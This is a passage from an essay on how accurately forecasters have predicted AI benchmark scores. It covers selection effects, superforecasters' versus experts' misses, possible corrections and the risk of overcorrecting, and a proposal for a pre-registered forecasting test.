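Test-makers look for problems that AI can't yet solve, and people like to write forecasting questions about the resulting tests. Record scores on these tests can rise even when AI has not improved. Suppose a test-maker gives the best current model 1,000 questions and throws out the 300 it gets right. That model scores 0% on the rest. Another model that is equally good but makes different mistakes will score above 0% and set a new record.

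Record scores can't fall, but a forecast of one can still be too high, as the AI Digest respondents' was on SWE-bench Verified.

Questions that ask for a date have a different problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts that each of 100 events is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. After two years, about 20 will have happened, all of them in the earliest fifth of the forecaster's distributions. Anyone who looked only at those 20 would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the pace of change.

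*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* had this problem with 41 questions about dates. Seven had resolved, six of them early and five before the 25th percentile of the community's forecast. The analysis then checked how many of all 41 the community had expected to resolve by that time. The community had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of doing so, and one of the four had resolved, which is about what those forecasts implied.

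The XPT's olympiad question has the same flaw. If no AI had won gold by July 2025, the question would still be open, and the institute would have reported only the three benchmark results. If the olympiad question is excluded, a calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters between 4% and 11% of the time, and as badly as the experts almost 30% of the time.

Surprises are also more likely to be written up and repeated. If 20 independent, well-calibrated groups each made one forecast, there would be a 64% chance that at least one result exceeded the 95th percentile of its forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, says that AI's abilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its account of Steinhardt's 2021 contest mentions only MATH and MMLU and omits adversarial CIFAR-10, on which the crowd predicted more progress than occurred.

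But selection can't explain all the misses. The organizers of the 2021 contest chose the MMLU question and its June 2023 deadline almost two years ahead, so the deadline did not depend on what AI did. LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath scores also had dates set in advance, and in 2026 AI passed the score the panel had forecast for 2030. A shared cause can explain several misses in one year, but it less easily explains misses in 2022, 2023 and 2026, when different models set the records and forecasters had time to adjust. After one surprise, a calibrated forecaster should be about as likely to guess too high next time as too low.

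By contrast, a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Most of the forecasts in the later Metaculus tournament came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If forecasts were slightly too high until 2021 and often too low afterward, it was probably AI that changed and not the forecasters, who would then have been slow to notice. A long-standing habit of expecting little change should have made the earlier forecasts too low as well.

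### What the misses say about superforecasters

Critics of superforecasters argue that a good record on wars and elections is no reason to trust their forecasts about AI. In the critics' view, the relevant record is their record on AI questions, and they have predicted AI test scores poorly.

In the superforecasters' defense, they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 XPT questions with known answers. If those questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated group should see about four results in the top tenth of its distributions. For the superforecasters, three AI results fell in that range. It is suspicious that all three concern the same subject, but a single surprise affecting all of them would produce the same pattern. Researchers had also been promising human-level machines for decades, so it was not foolish in 2022 to discount the latest excitement.

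Critics also sometimes infer too much about long-range forecasts from these misses. Epoch AI points out that people can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting test scores to rise slowly, because they may think the tests measure the wrong things. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Superforecasters who gave late dates for AGI might be right for Erdil's reasons, even though their MMLU forecasts were wrong.

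AI's effects also depend on regulation, business and politics, and no group has a long record of predicting all of these together with AI's abilities. If experts predicted four test scores more accurately, that is a good reason to prefer their forecasts of a fifth, but a much weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of unemployment or the risk of war.

### Four possible corrections

Forecasters can counter status quo bias by starting from the recent trend and requiring a reason to depart from it, but only where there is a trend to extend. This would have helped on FrontierMath, though it would have overshot on MATH in 2023. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what the world would be like in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while working, and roughly how much computation the largest training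 run of 2024 would use. But he also predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided among ideological groups with separate technology, neither of which happened as described.

Nardo concludes that methods that predict technical progress well often can't be applied to politics, or give the wrong answer when they are. There is no graph to extend when the question is whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. (Kokotajlo's success is itself a selected case, since people remember the essay because so much of it came true.)

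Forecasters could also widen their ranges. A commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that so few people had tried MATH in 2021 that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, while admitting that this was hindsight. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to scores above some level and considers raising it to 15%. If the right figure is 5%, the change makes the average Brier score worse by 0.01. If the right figure is 25%, the change improves it by 0.03. The change is therefore worth making if the forecaster sees more than a one in four chance that the right figure is 25% rather than 5%. In forecasts of record scores, all the extra probability should go to higher values. Widening the range would still not raise a median that is too low.

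*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. XPT participants must wait until 2030 for their next large set of answers. Yearly scores would reveal errors much sooner, but one year's results all depend on how AI happened to progress that year, so forecasters who reacted strongly to a single year of bad scores might draw the wrong conclusion.

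Mixed panels offer a modest benefit. Averaging the forecasts of the XPT's two groups would have put the probability of the MATH result at 15.4% and of the olympiad gold at 5.5%. Both forecasts are better than the superforecasters' and worse than the experts'. On carbon capture, the average of the two medians would have been further from the truth than the superforecasters' median. Mixing the groups makes sense for people who don't know which group to trust, but it can't remove an error that both groups share.

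### The danger of overcorrecting

A correction that suits one group of forecasters can ruin the forecasts of another. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's crowd expected MATH and MMLU scores to rise by a total of about 19 points over the following year, and they rose by 38. Someone who took this as a general rule would have doubled every later forecast of a gain. Here is what that rule would have done to the AI Digest survey for 2025:

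| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast with the gain doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 100% (the maximum) | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 89% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 95.5% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 78% | 40.7% |

Doubling would have improved the forecast for Cybench but made the other three worse, raising the average error from about 10 points to about 22. The survey's respondents already expected rapid progress, so they did not need a correction designed for people who don't expect it. Forecasters who have read about the earlier misses may also have raised their own numbers, in which case raising them again would correct the same error twice.

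### A test designed in advance

In a better test, the organizers would publish the questions, deadlines, scoring and planned analysis before collecting any forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of forecasting questions. A similar program could select the AI benchmarks, so that the organizers didn't pick them by hand. It would take every benchmark that met a published rule, such as having at least five scores from the previous two years, whether or not the benchmark was famous or nearly solved.

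Half of the questions would be about AI and half about slower fields, such as energy costs, public health and farming. Some questions should be about quantities that can fall as well as rise. The same superforecasters and experts would have to answer every question with a full probability distribution. Each question would have a fixed deadline, and the organizers would not count any result before then.

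The organizers would score the XPT's no-change and trend rules alongside the human forecasters, and would choose the trend rule's scale beforehand. Each rule would need a range as well as a single number, and the organizers could base that range on the rule's past errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that judging by calibration can penalize useful forecasts, and that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate. The organizers should therefore report several measures and name the main one in the plan.

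Correlation between questions makes a bias harder to detect. Researchers need roughly 80 unrelated questions to have about an 80% chance of detecting that events given a 10% probability actually happen 20% of the time. If the average correlation between questions is r, then n questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 80 questions about a single year are equivalent to about nine unrelated ones, and no number of questions about that year can be equivalent to more than ten. If the organizers instead asked 20 questions a year for four years, and the years were unrelated, the 80 questions would be equivalent to about 28. That is too few to detect a doubling reliably, but enough to detect that events given 10% happen 40% of the time, which takes about 13 unrelated questions.

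The organizers would also define a high percentile in advance as more change in the recent direction than the forecaster expected. The main possibilities would then predict different results:

| If forecasters | AI questions | Slower fields |
|---|---|---|
| expect too little change in general | Mostly high percentiles | Mostly high percentiles |
| underestimate AI in particular | Mostly high percentiles | Evenly spread |
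| give ranges that are too narrow | Many at both extremes over several years | Many at both extremes |
| are well calibrated but meet one surprising advance | High in one year, evenly spread in others | Evenly spread |

The mechanical rules would help interpret the first two rows. If forecasters did worse than the trend rule on AI but better than it in the slower fields, they would have a reason to follow trends more closely when forecasting AI and keep their usual methods elsewhere. If the trend rule missed the AI results by as much as the forecasters did, following it would not have helped them.
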